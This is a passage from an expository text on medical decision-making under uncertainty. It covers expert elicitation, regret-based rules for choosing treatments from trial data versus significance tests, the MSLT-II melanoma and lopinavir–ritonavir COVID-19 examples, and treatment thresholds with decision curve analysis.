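The versions differ mainly in how they handle disagreement. In the Sheffield method, experts answer alone and then discuss their differences with a trained facilitator. If they cannot agree, they consider what a rational, impartial observer would conclude from the discussion. In the Delphi method, experts see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. Roger Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. In one study of antibiotic resistance, the ten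 test questions were about resistance rates in past years. Test questions are the most direct check on whether an expert's probabilities are reliable, but they require past data on similar questions, and such data are often missing for a new treatment.

Everyday practice is much less careful. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE from 2018 and 2019. Of these, 23 used expert opinion in some form, for 173 model inputs in total, but only 4 of the assessments gave specific details of the method, such as the questionnaire.

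Good elicitation also takes time. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Comprehensive Uncertainty Assessment in Health Economic Modeling*, Petersohn, Grimm and colleagues tried to quantify every uncertainty in one model of treatment for narrowed leg arteries. Experts supplied distributions for eight inputs, but the team could not cover everything because they lacked enough time, money and access to clinicians, and had little guidance on uncertainty about the model's structure.

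### Whether to insist on numbers

Manski holds that qualitative discussion cannot weigh trade-offs rigorously. He gives the example of a patient at risk of an illness, who can have either regular check-ups or aggressive treatment. Knowing that aggressive treatment prevents more illness but causes more side effects does not settle the choice, which depends on how large the two effects are. Similarly, whether the formula pB − (1 − p)H is positive depends on the sizes of p, B and H.

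Critics of requiring numerical probabilities reply that a number can hide ignorance. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident when compared with actual outcomes. A doctor pressed for a number may say "10%" with no more basis than for "unlikely", and a colleague may then treat the figure as a measurement. Many professionals prefer words for this reason.

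The worry is sound, but it applies more to single figures than to numbers in general. Manski himself criticises "incredible certitude", his name for exact predictions that rest on strong but unsupported assumptions, and recommends ranges instead. Words make overconfidence harder to detect, because nobody can check whether events called "unlikely" happen as often as they should unless the word has an agreed range of probabilities. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts at first resisted putting numbers beside their verbal forecasts, partly because the figures might look scientifically calculated, but got used to it over eight years.

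Grimm and colleagues would express as much uncertainty as possible in probability distributions, give ranges where that is not feasible, and report scenarios and written statements alongside. They accept that some judgements of impact will be subjective, but think it is better to state these openly than to let them influence the decision unnoticed.

One practical approach is to calculate which probabilities would change the choice, then check whether the expert's verbal judgements rule them out. In the example, the doctor can ask a colleague whether the illness is more common than one in 37, or whether the drug is more likely to work than not. An expert who can't give a probability may still answer such questions with confidence.

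The weakness of this method is that an analyst who checks each doubt separately can describe two doubts as unimportant when together they would change the decision. With a prior of 10%, the doctor should follow the test even if there is a 50% chance that the drug does not work. The same is true with a prior of 5% if the drug certainly works. But with a prior of 5% and a 50% chance that the drug does not work, never treating has a lower expected loss (0.50) than following the test (0.53). Doubts that might act together therefore need at least rough numbers, even if only ranges.

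## Choosing a treatment from trial data

A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments at random. This removes the problem with the records of treatments A and B, where nobody knew how the doctors had chosen. But one group may still do better by luck, so a health service needs a rule for choosing a treatment from the results.

The conventional rule is a hypothesis test. The service starts by assuming that the new treatment is no better than the standard one, and adopts it only if such a good trial result would be unlikely under that assumption. In a one-sided 5% test, a new treatment exactly as good as the standard one has a 5% chance of passing. Researchers call a passing result "statistically significant".

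The empirical success rule is to choose the treatment with the better average result in the trial, even if its lead comes down to one patient, and to toss a coin if there is a tie. Like any rule for choosing a treatment from trial data, it is a decision rule in Wald's sense, so we can compare it with other rules in each possible state of the world.

### The chance of a mistake times its size

With two treatments, a rule's expected regret in a given state is the probability that it leads to the worse treatment, multiplied by how much worse that treatment is.

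Suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, or arm, and the true success rates are 50% for the standard treatment and 55% for the new one. The estimated difference is roughly normal around 0.05, with a standard error of

√(0.50 × 0.50/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.071.

It falls below zero with probability 0.24, so the expected regret of empirical success is 0.24 × 0.05 = 0.012. To pass the one-sided 5% test, the estimate must be above 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.116. It falls short of this with probability 0.83, which gives an expected regret of 0.041. If the new treatment is the worse one, the picture reverses:

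| True success rates | Regret, empirical success | Regret, 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| New 55%, standard 50% | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| New 50%, standard 55% | 0.012 | 0.0005 |

Neither rule dominates the other. If these were the only two states, the test would have lower expected regret for anyone who thought the new treatment had less than about a 28% chance of being better.

We can also ask which prior would make the test the Bayes decision. An estimated difference of 0.116, just enough to pass, is about ten times as probable if the new treatment is better as if it is worse. The test is therefore the best rule for someone who starts with odds of ten to one against the new treatment, or who starts with even odds but thinks that wrongly adopting a treatment is ten times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. Some people may hold such views, but with 1,000 patients per arm, the same 5% test would require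 odds of about 1,600 to one, and a larger trial is no reason to think worse of a treatment beforehand. The minimax estimate of a proportion also implied a prior that changed with the sample size.

### How many patients a trial needs

Expected regret is largest when the difference between two treatments is moderate. If they are nearly equal, choosing the worse one does little harm, and if they are very different, the trial rarely leads to the wrong choice. With 145 patients per arm, *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) puts the peak for the empirical success rule at a difference of about 3 percentage points, where the chance of error is about 35%. For a conventional test, the peak is at about 8 points, where the chance of error is about 60%.

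Under the normal approximation, the largest expected regret is about 0.17 standard errors for empirical success and 0.84 for the one-sided 5% test. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so the test needs about (0.84/0.17)² ≈ 24 times as many patients to give the same guarantee. Exact calculations by Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, agree. For outcomes that are either success or failure, the numbers of patients needed per arm are:

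| Largest expected regret allowed | Empirical success | One-sided 5% test | One-sided 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 145 | 3,488 | 7,963 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 138 | 310 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

These finite-sample results hold for a trial of a given size, not just in the limit of very large trials. In 2004 Manski proved that with n patients per arm and outcomes between 0 and 1, the largest expected regret of empirical success is at most 0.43/√n. The bound is simple but conservative, and a trial sized by it would have 1,840 patients per arm where 145 are enough. In 2009 Stoye showed that when outcomes are success or failure and the arms are equal in size, no rule has a lower maximum regret than empirical success.

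Trial designers usually choose a sample size to achieve a given power, the probability that a treatment passes the test if its true effect has a specified size. For 80% power to detect a difference of 10 points with a one-sided 5% test, they need 309 patients per arm. The expected regret at that difference is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Expected regret can be higher at smaller differences, where the test fails more often, and Manski and Tetenov put its maximum at 0.034.

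Someone using the regret approach still has to decide how much regret is acceptable. Manski and Tetenov suggest setting the limit at the smallest difference between treatments that matters clinically, which researchers already have to specify for power calculations. That limit looks too generous. One study of blood pressure drugs set the difference at 15 percentage points, and by the table a comparison of two drugs would then need only one patient on each. If the true difference is Δ, empirical success with one patient per arm picks the worse drug with probability (1 − Δ)/2, so the expected regret is Δ(1 − Δ)/2. This is at most 0.125, which is within the limit of 0.15. It reaches that maximum when one drug is 50 points better than the other, and the doctor would then choose the worse drug a quarter of the time.

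Averaging can hide such large losses. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) squares the regret before averaging it, so large losses count for more. In a trial sized by a power calculation, the test still does much worse than the best rule under this measure, whose worst-case average squared regret is only about 8% of the test's.

Minimax regret is also a poor guide when patients in the trial could otherwise have had the better treatment. *How Much to Experiment?* (2026) considers an organisation that tries two options on part of a fixed population and gives the apparent winner to the rest. Unless the organisation can put a strong limit on how large the effect might be, the criterion may rank every feasible sample size equally. If it can, the recommended sample size depends heavily on the limit it chooses.

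### Several treatments, several kinds of patient

Hypothesis tests are awkward to use for choosing among more than two treatments. *Statistical Decision Properties of Imprecise Trials Assessing COVID-19 Drugs* (Manski and Tetenov, 2020) considers a trial with 500 patients on standard care and 250 on each of four new drugs. Mortality is 25% with standard care and 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% with drugs A to D. A doctor who adopts a drug only if it passes a test adjusted for the four comparisons chooses A, the best, after 71% of such trials and stays with standard care after 26%. A doctor who follows the empirical success rule, choosing the treatment with the lowest mortality in the trial, chooses A after 93% of trials and B after nearly all the others. The expected regret is 0.0275 with the test and 0.0035 with empirical success.

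Because patients differ, a doctor can apply the empirical success rule separately within each subgroup. Researchers often leave out subgroup results because the groups are too small for a statistically significant finding, but the rule doesn't require one. If the aim is a low average regret over all patients, rarer groups should have fewer trial participants, but more than in proportion to their share of the population. Manski and Tetenov's bound is lowest when a group's sample size is proportional to the two-thirds power of that share, so a group eight times as common needs four times as many participants.

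### When a median matters more than an average

All these results concern average outcomes. A health service might care more about median survival, or about how the worst-off tenth of patients do. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov look for the minimax-regret rule when the aim is a high median or other quantile in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2023, revised January 2026). For outcomes between 0 and 1 and a trial with patients on both treatments, they find that every rule is equally good by this criterion, because all rules, even those that ignore the data, have a maximum regret of 1, the largest possible.

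An example with outcomes of 1 for success and 0 for failure shows why. The median outcome is 1 if more than half of patients succeed and 0 if fewer do. Suppose treatment A succeeds in 50.1% of patients and B in 49%. Always using A gives a median of 1. With 100 patients per arm, the empirical success rule picks A only about 56% of the time. Averaged over all possible trials, about 49.6% of patients succeed, so the median is 0 and the regret is 1. For any rule, some pair of success rates close to one half also gives a regret of 1.

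Minimax regret gives an equally unhelpful answer when the trial includes only the new treatment and the old one's median is already known. Whatever the trial finds, the service should never adopt the new treatment if the known median is above 0.5 and can always adopt it if the median is below 0.5. This is a reason to distrust minimax regret for medians when every state is allowed, not to ignore trials. In the worst states, a tiny change in success rates has an enormous effect on the median. The result also depends on taking the median over trials and patients together. Guggenberger and colleagues discuss alternatives that average over trials.

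### The melanoma trial

The MSLT-II trial enrolled 1,939 patients with melanoma, a skin cancer, that had reached a nearby lymph node. Surgeons removed the remaining nodes in the area from 971 patients and monitored the other 968 by ultrasound. Removal might prevent the cancer from spreading, but it can cause lymphoedema, a chronic swelling. The investigators chose a sample size that gave 83% power to detect a 5-percentage-point difference in three-year survival from melanoma.

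*Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* (2019), also by Manski and Tetenov, recalculates the trial's sample size from expected regret. A patient's welfare is 1 for surviving three years and 0 for dying sooner, minus 0.2 for lymphoedema, a figure based on interviews with patients. The model assumes that ultrasound monitoring has no side effects and that doctors will choose the option with the higher average welfare in the trial. The investigators had planned for a 17% chance of missing a 5-point difference, so the paper sets the acceptable expected regret at 0.17 × 0.05 = 0.0085. With 244 patients per arm, or 488 in all, the largest expected regret across all possible rates of survival and lymphoedema is just below that figure.

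The investigators accepted the figure of 0.0085 at one particular difference between the treatments, not as a worst case. If doctors had followed the planned two-sided test and looked only at survival, the largest expected regret of the full trial would have been about 0.023, so the small trial with empirical success gives a better guarantee than the full trial with the test. It is fairer to compare the two sizes under the same rule. With empirical success, the full trial would lower the largest expected regret from 0.0085 to about 0.0043, or 42 more three-year survivors among every 10,000 later patients in the worst case. Whether this justifies enrolling another 1,451 people depends on how many patients will face the choice, which the regret limit does not account for.

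*Clinical Significance of Distant Metastasis-Free Survival (DMFS) in Melanoma* reports three-year melanoma survival of 86% in both arms. Another review, *The Role and Necessity of Sentinel Lymph Node Biopsy for Invasive Melanoma*, gives lymphoedema rates of 24.1% after removal and 6.3% with monitoring. Average welfare was therefore 0.86 − 0.2 × 0.241 = 0.81 with removal and 0.86 − 0.2 × 0.063 = 0.85 with monitoring. A test of survival alone finds no difference, but a doctor who also counts lymphoedema has a clear reason to prefer monitoring. If those rates were exactly right and the two outcomes were independent, a trial of 488 patients would have favoured monitoring about 87% of the time, and the full trial about 99%.

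These calculations assume that later patients will respond like those in the trial. If a fifth of later patients are of a type the trial excluded, and nothing is known about how they respond, the bound on regret in Manski and Tetenov's 2015 paper rises by up to 0.2. That increase is far larger than the difference in the bound between trials of 488 and 1,939 patients. Some of the money saved by running a smaller trial might therefore be better spent on recruiting a wider range of people.

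### Lopinavir–ritonavir

Early in the pandemic, researchers in China tested the HIV drugs lopinavir and ritonavir on patients with severe COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients assigned to the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care alone. Mortality was 5.8 percentage points lower with the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* recounts that the researchers had already enlarged the trial from 160 patients because the earlier result was not significant. They concluded that they had observed "no benefit" beyond standard care.

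Manski and Tetenov objected that the trial was too small for this conclusion. If the drugs had cut mortality from 25% to 15%, a trial of this design would have failed to find a significant benefit 57% of the time. With 100 patients per arm, they put the largest expected regret at 0.071 for the conventional two-sided test and 0.012 for empirical success. The test would have needed 4,000 patients per arm to reduce its largest expected regret to about 0.012. A doctor who followed empirical success would have prescribed the drugs.

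That doctor would probably have been wrong. The RECOVERY trial compared lopinavir–ritonavir with usual care in British hospitals (Horby, Mafham and colleagues, 2020, *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*). *Efficacy of antiviral therapies for COVID-19*, a systematic review, reports that 374 of 1,616 patients on the drugs died within 28 days (23%), compared with 767 of 3,424 on usual care (22%). The ratio of the two death rates was 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.91 to 1.17. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* combined the available trials, which included about 8,000 patients, and found a ratio of 1.01.

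This is weaker evidence against the critics of significance than it may seem, because a rule with low maximum regret keeps losses low on average across trials and can still give a wrong recommendation in one of them. Someone who rarely adopts anything will be right about every useless drug, so a comparison of the rules' records must also count the useful drugs that doctors rejected after small trials. The mistake would also have caused few extra deaths. If mortality really was 0.7 points higher with the drugs, a trial like the Chinese one would have favoured them about 45% of the time, for an expected regret of about 0.003.

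The outcome exposes a weakness in treating a new drug and standard care as equals. Manski and Tetenov give two reasons to do so: nobody had shown that standard care for COVID-19 worked well, and it would be unethical to run a trial of a treatment that doctors expected to be worse. Both are reasonable, but the choice was between standard care and standard care plus two drugs. Even if the drugs don't help, they have side effects and cost money, and a calculation based on deaths alone counts none of this as a loss.

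The estimated benefit was about one standard error above zero, so a flat prior would again give an 84% probability of a benefit. Suppose instead a doctor expects most such drugs to do little, and uses a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. The probability of a benefit is then about 62%, and the expected reduction in mortality falls from 5.8 points to 0.6. If only deaths mattered, this doctor should still prescribe the drugs, as should anyone with a normal prior centred on zero. But side effects could outweigh a gain of 0.6 points. The doctor can decide whether they do by comparing the gain with the harm, without considering statistical significance.

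A third option was to use the drugs only in a clinical trial, as the US treatment guidelines recommended. The guidelines relied on the lack of statistical significance, which is weak support, but the advice was sensible because a much larger trial could soon settle the question. Neither rule in the comparison includes waiting for more data, and Manski and Tetenov say that methods for such cases have yet to be developed.

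### Fisher's objection and readers with different losses

Fisher gave the best-known defence of keeping losses out of statistics, holding that they have no place in scientific inference. Trial reports lend this view some practical support, because their readers have different losses. One melanoma patient may dread lymphoedema while another hardly minds it, and a hospital manager has other concerns. If the researchers based their conclusion on one set of losses, that conclusion would be wrong for many readers.

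This argument supports reporting the facts and letting readers supply the losses, but it gives little support to deciding by significance. A fixed threshold also implies a weighting of one mistake against the other, about ten to one in the earlier example, but the weighting is left unstated. Readers with different losses need an estimate for every outcome they might care about, with its uncertainty, and the conventional practice can omit this. Manski and Tetenov point to the first report on another COVID-19 drug, remdesivir, in which median recovery time fell from 15 days to 11 and mortality within 14 days fell from 11.9% to 7.1%. The researchers drew a conclusion only about recovery time, because the result for mortality narrowly missed significance.

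Tests with fixed error rates do offer one guarantee that doesn't require agreement about losses. If researchers test many useless treatments at the 5% level, only about 5% of them will pass. This limits how often researchers report effects that don't exist. It does not mean that 95% of the treatments that pass are useful, because that share also depends on how many of the tested treatments were useful.

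Unlike Fisher, Jerzy Neyman, who developed this kind of test with Egon Pearson, saw a test as a rule for "inductive behavior", a way of choosing actions. Neyman (1962), in *Two Breakthroughs in the Theory of Statistical Decision Making*, dismissed theories of inference built on confidence and belief, which he thought solved no problem but could create the illusion that they did. If a test is a rule for action, though, it has to be compared with other rules by their consequences. For a doctor choosing between two available treatments, the usual 5% test does badly in that comparison unless the doctor has strong reasons to doubt the new treatment.

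### Tests as a screen for applicants

The case for statistical tests is stronger when drug regulators use them. Companies choose which drugs to submit and profit from approval whether or not the drugs work, but the usual comparison ignores this choice and takes the treatment in the trial as given. Tetenov, a critic of tests in clinical practice, showed in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) that a regulator can use a test to discourage companies from submitting bad drugs.

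Suppose a trial costs the company $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion. If the regulator used empirical success, a drug no better than the standard treatment would have a 50% chance of approval. The company would expect to gain 0.5 × $1,000 million − $50 million = $450 million from submitting it, so the regulator could expect many such drugs. With a one-sided 5% test, the expected gain is 0.05 × $1,000 million − $50 million = 0. In general, if a trial costs c and approval is worth b, a test with a level of at most c/b ensures that a company cannot expect to profit from a drug it knows is no better than the standard treatment.

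Here the regulator faces a real opponent, the company, unlike the doctor in Wald's game against nature. The company knows more about the drug than the regulator does and will take advantage of a lenient rule. A strict test can be worthwhile even though it rejects some good drugs, if it keeps enough bad ones from being submitted. Comparisons of regret that hold the set of drugs fixed omit this benefit.

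Under this argument, the test's level should vary with the cost of the trial and the size of the market, so 5% is not always right. A 20% test would be strict enough if approval were worth only $250 million, but the regulator would need a 1% test if approval were worth $5 billion. Regulators conventionally use the same level for very different drugs. The simple version of the argument also assumes that the company pays for one trial and reports it honestly. A company that could run several trials and submit only the best would have a better chance of getting a useless drug approved.

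The argument also does not apply to doctors choosing between treatments already in use. *Trial Size for Near-Optimal Choice Between Surveillance and Aggressive Treatment* makes this distinction and limits its conclusions to trials like MSLT-II, which researchers run to guide practice rather than to win approval. No company stood to gain a licence from that trial, so a strict test would not have screened anyone out. A regulator can reasonably demand strong evidence before a drug reaches the market, and a doctor can then choose among the approved drugs by their average results, including side effects.

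## Treatment thresholds for individual patients

A trial can show how much a drug helps people who have an illness, but doctors often have to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the illness. In 1975, the American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely an illness must be before treatment does more good than harm.

### The treatment threshold

As before, let B be the benefit of treating an ill patient, H the harm of treating a healthy one and p the probability of illness. The expected benefit, pB, equals the expected harm, (1 − p)H, when

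p = H/(H + B).

This value is the treatment threshold, and the doctor should treat when p is above it. In the test-and-treat example, H is 1 and B is 10 − 2 = 8, so the threshold is 1/9, as found earlier.

In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), so it depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives examples at both extremes. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy to a patient with a suspicious lung lesion.

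A low threshold leads to treating many patients who do not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and Dale (2017), in *Rational decision making in medicine*, cite an estimate that the benefit of treating suspected tuberculosis is about 36 times the harm, which puts the threshold at about a 2.7% probability of disease. Among patients just above that threshold, about 36 in 37 would not have tuberculosis, yet treating them all would still do slightly more good than harm.

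### Adding a test

If a test is available, the doctor can also test first and treat only if the result is positive. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) shows that the single threshold then splits into two. The doctor should do nothing below the testing threshold and treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold. For the free test in the example, these thresholds are the 1/37 and 1/2 found earlier.

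Most tests have some cost or risk. Let t be the loss from the test itself, s the probability of a positive result in an ill patient and f the probability of one in a healthy patient. Compared with doing nothing, following the test gains psB from treating ill patients but loses (1 − p)fH from treating healthy ones, and also loses t. Setting the total to zero gives

testing threshold = (fH + t)/(fH + sB).

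Comparing the test with treating everyone in the same way gives

test-treatment threshold = [(1 − f)H − t]/[(1 − f)H + (1 − s)B].

If the test in the example had a loss of 0.1, it would be worthwhile for probabilities of illness between about 4% and 44%. The range narrows as the loss t rises, and when t reaches about 0.62, the two thresholds meet at a probability of 1/9. A test with a greater loss is never worthwhile.

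*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this reasoning to rural Burkina Faso. Without a test, fever alone is enough reason to treat a child where malaria is common. When a rapid test is available, doctors should use it only if its result could change what they do.

The formulas assume that s and f are fixed, but many tests return a number, and a cut-off determines whether it counts as positive or negative. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating this cut-off as fixed leads to too little testing, because the best cut-off depends on how probable the illness was before the test. If half of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones have a strongly positive result, that result multiplies the odds of illness by 50. A doctor who treats only after a strongly positive result can usefully give a free test to patients whose prior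 probability of illness is as low as 1 in 400, instead of 1 in 37.

### Treatments that prevent an event

Some treatments are meant to prevent an event, such as a second blood clot. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues warn that analysts can easily count the risk of such an event twice, once as the probability of "illness" and again in the benefit of treatment. They avoid this by treating the predisposition as certain and comparing the harm of treatment with the reduction in risk. If treatment reduces the risk by a fraction r and causes harm h, on a scale where the harm of the event is 1, then treatment is worthwhile when the untreated risk is above h/r.

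Suppose a drug prevents 80% of new clots but causes major bleeding in 2% of patients. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take it if their risk of a clot is above 0.02/0.8 = 2.5%. For someone who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 5%.

Casali and colleagues describe a similar choice in cancer treatment. After surgery, a patient can have adjuvant therapy, drug treatment meant to destroy any remaining cancer cells. If it reduces the risk of relapse by 20%, a patient with a 50% risk gains 10 percentage points, but a patient with a 5% risk gains only 1. Suppose both think the side effects are as bad as a 2% chance of relapse. The threshold for treatment is then a relapse risk of 0.02/0.2 = 10%, so the first patient should accept the therapy and the second should refuse it. A patient who thinks the side effects are as bad as a 12% chance of relapse should refuse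 it at either risk.

The doctor can take the 20% relative reduction from a trial and the patient's own risk from records of similar cases. Casali and colleagues caution that the relative reduction may not be the same at every level of risk. They also consider it a common mistake to tell patients only the relative reduction, which would be the same for both of these patients.

### Decision curve analysis

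Doctors often get the probability of illness from a prediction model, a formula that combines facts such as age, symptoms and test results. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin developed, scores a model by the treatment decisions it leads to. The score is its net benefit:

(true positives/n) − (false positives/n) × threshold/(1 − threshold).

Here n is the number of patients, true positives are ill patients whom the doctor would treat, and false positives are healthy patients whom the doctor would treat. The last factor is the threshold expressed as odds, H/B. A threshold of 1/9 gives odds of 1/8, so the harm of eight needless treatments equals the benefit of one necessary treatment.

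The same formula can be used to score the test in the example. If 10% of patients are ill, 9% of all patients are true positives and 18% are false positives, so following the test has a score of 0.09 − 0.18/8 = 0.0675. Treating everyone has a score of 0.10 − 0.90/8 = −0.0125, and treating no one has a score of 0. These scores restate the expected losses of 0.46, 1.10 and 1.00 calculated earlier. Each score is the reduction in expected loss compared with never treating, divided by B, which is 8. For the test, this is (1.00 − 0.46)/8 = 0.0675. For every 100 patients, following the test is therefore as useful as treating 6.75 who are ill and none who are healthy.

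A decision curve plots the net benefit for a range of thresholds, because patients differ in how they weigh benefit and harm:

| Threshold | Follow the test | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 0.0675 | −0.0125 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.045 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.030 | −0.500 | 0 |

Treating only patients who test positive is best when the treatment threshold is between 1.4% and 33%, the probabilities of illness after a negative and a positive result. Outside that range, the test result can't change the decision.

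If one strategy is best across all reasonable thresholds, researchers can recommend it without asking each patient. If not, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues propose comparing the individual's threshold with the curve (*A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis*, 2010). The scores also depend on how common the illness is, so a model that does well in a hospital may do badly elsewhere. For example, if 60% of patients were ill and the threshold was 1/9, treating everyone would score 0.55 and following the test would score 0.53.

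### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Researchers often judge a model by its mean square error, the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. Manski objects that this measure has little to do with patient care. An error matters only if the predicted and true probabilities fall on opposite sides of the treatment threshold, and then the harm depends on how far the true probability is from the threshold.

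Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 20% probability of illness and the other half have a 50% probability. Model A predicts 10% and 50%, and model B predicts 60% and 90%. A's mean squared error is 0.005, while B's is 0.16, 32 times as large. But if the threshold for treatment is 1/9, a doctor who uses A leaves the first group untreated, which raises each of those patients' expected loss from 1.2 to 2. A doctor who uses B treats everyone, which is the right decision for both groups.

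Another common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen healthy one. Halving every prediction would not change the area, but it would move a patient with a predicted 20% probability of illness below the threshold.

Relative risk can mislead in a similar way. In Manski's example, one marker separates patients with a 12% risk from those with an 8% risk, and another separates patients with a 0.012% risk from those with a 0.008% risk. The relative risk is 1.5 for both. With a treatment threshold of 1/9, or about 11%, only the first marker would change who gets treatment.

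Manski also criticizes sensitivity and specificity, the probabilities that a test is correct in ill and healthy patients respectively. He argues that doctors know the test result and want to predict the illness. If he means that the two figures are useless, he goes too far. As he acknowledges, doctors who know how common the illness is can use them in Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that a patient is ill.

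### One cut-off for different patients

*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) studies what happens when doctors compare a patient's predicted probability of illness with a cut-off that may be wrong. In its model, treatment leaves ill and healthy patients equally well off, as surgery might if it always cured a tumour that could be malignant. If utility is 1 for an untreated healthy patient, 0 for an untreated ill patient and U for any treated patient, the correct cut-off is 1 − U.

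One of their calculations has four equally common types of patient, with thresholds of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. A doctor who knew each type's true risk and used the right thresholds would have no regret. With the best single cut-off for all four types, the largest average regret was 0.28. A doctor could do better by ignoring the predictions, always treating the two types with low thresholds and never treating the other two. The largest regret would then be 0.20.

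Few treatments have thresholds that differ this much between patients, and the calculation allows for every possible pattern of risks. When Dominitz and Manski assumed that risk never falls from one type to the next, the largest regret with accurate predictions and a single cut-off fell to 0.15.

They also found that the treatment threshold is not always the best cut-off for a model that fits the data poorly. When every type had a threshold of 50%, a straight-line model's largest regret was 0.34 with a cut-off of 50%, but 0.30 with a cut-off of 30% or 70%.

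Some guidelines use a single cut-off. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, a group of US cancer centres, recommends some form of preventive treatment for women whose predicted risk of breast cancer over the next five years is above 1.7%. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation of this figure in the documentation. A threshold of 1.7% would be right if the benefit of treatment to a woman who would develop cancer were about 58 times the harm to one who would not. The guideline uses the same cut-off regardless of a woman's age and other illnesses, although that ratio probably varies with both.

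### Asking about regret

Finding a person's threshold requires their ratio of benefit to harm. Tsalatsanis and colleagues consider the standard gamble and the time trade-off too slow and difficult, and suggest two questions instead, each answered on a scale from 0 to 100. How much would you regret failing to give a treatment that turned out to be necessary? How much would you regret giving one that turned out to be unnecessary? Someone who answers 60 and 30 thinks the first mistake is twice as bad as the second, so their threshold is 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Answers of 80 and 10 would give the threshold of 1/9 in the example.

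The questions were written for doctors, but patients could answer them too. The method is quick, but it assumes that a rating of 60 means twice as much regret as a rating of 30, and nothing in the questions ensures this. The standard gamble avoids the problem by asking people what risks they would accept.

This approach averages regret over the probability of illness, whereas minimax regret looks at the worst case. Averaging therefore leads to the same formulas as expected utility, including the one for net benefit. Djulbegovic and Elqayam (2017), in *Many faces of rationality*, suggest that expected utility may suit policy decisions, while approaches that allow for emotions such as regret may suit individual patients. The two approaches give different treatment thresholds only if people's ratings of regret differ from their utilities.

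### Whether doctors follow thresholds

In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) gave 41 people, all but two of them practising physicians, six written cases. Three concerned a possible pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), always with a probability of 50%. The other three concerned a possible relapse of acute myeloid leukaemia. The cases differed in how large the benefit of treatment was compared with the harm:

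| Benefit compared with harm | Would treat embolism | Would treat leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 88% |
| Medium | 98% | 66% |
| Low | 39% | 20% |

The doctors' choices moved in the direction the threshold formula predicts. But the published benefits and harms favoured treatment even in the low-benefit cases, so most doctors went against expected utility as the researchers calculated it. They did so even though the survey had explained the threshold rule and 71% said they knew the principles of decision analysis.

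The doctors also answered the two regret questions for each case. In the low-benefit cases, thresholds based on their answers matched 76% of the choices about embolism and 61% of those about leukaemia. A model that combined these thresholds with the published figures fitted best overall, though not in every case.

The researchers concluded that doctors do not appear to follow expected utility. Their data also fit the simpler explanation that the doctors valued the outcomes differently from the published figures. In the low-benefit embolism case, the median doctor thought the two mistakes were almost equally bad, which gives a threshold of about 50%. The probability of embolism in the case was also about 50%, so a doctor with those values would have had little reason to prefer either choice. The sample was small, and no real patients were involved.

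*The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* estimated both of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds from clinicians' answers to written cases. The clinicians tended to test when they thought the probability of influenza was above about 24% and to treat when they thought it was above about 63%. After they saw a home test result, the thresholds were 26% and 59%. This suggests that clinicians' thresholds are fairly stable, but not that they are the best ones for patients.

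### Unstable values and unknown probabilities

One objection to using thresholds at the bedside is that patients' utilities are too unstable. Casali and colleagues discuss patients who must choose between losing an organ and keeping it with a lower chance of cure. Suppose removing the larynx cures 80% of patients and a treatment that preserves it cures 70%. If a cure without the larynx has a utility of 0.9, removal has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, slightly better than the 0.70 for preserving it. If the utility is 0.85, removal has an expected utility of only 0.68 and is the worse choice. People's answers can easily change by this much, and Xu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the same people's medical choices nine months apart.

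The doctor can work out the utility at which the choice changes, here 0.875, and check whether the patient's answers are clearly on one side of it. If they are not, Casali and colleagues offer an alternative that needs no utilities. The doctor calculates the probability of each outcome under each treatment, and the patient compares them directly. The choice then doesn't depend on a doubtful utility, though the patient's values are no more stable than before.

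The threshold can also change during an illness. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that waiting is more dangerous for a severely ill patient, so the threshold should fall if the patient gets worse. It also notes that researchers have not agreed on how best to determine the threshold.

The other main objection is that doctors rarely know the probabilities. Casali and colleagues accept that these can be hard to find, for example because the tumours in published studies of sarcoma vary so much. But a rough range is enough if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

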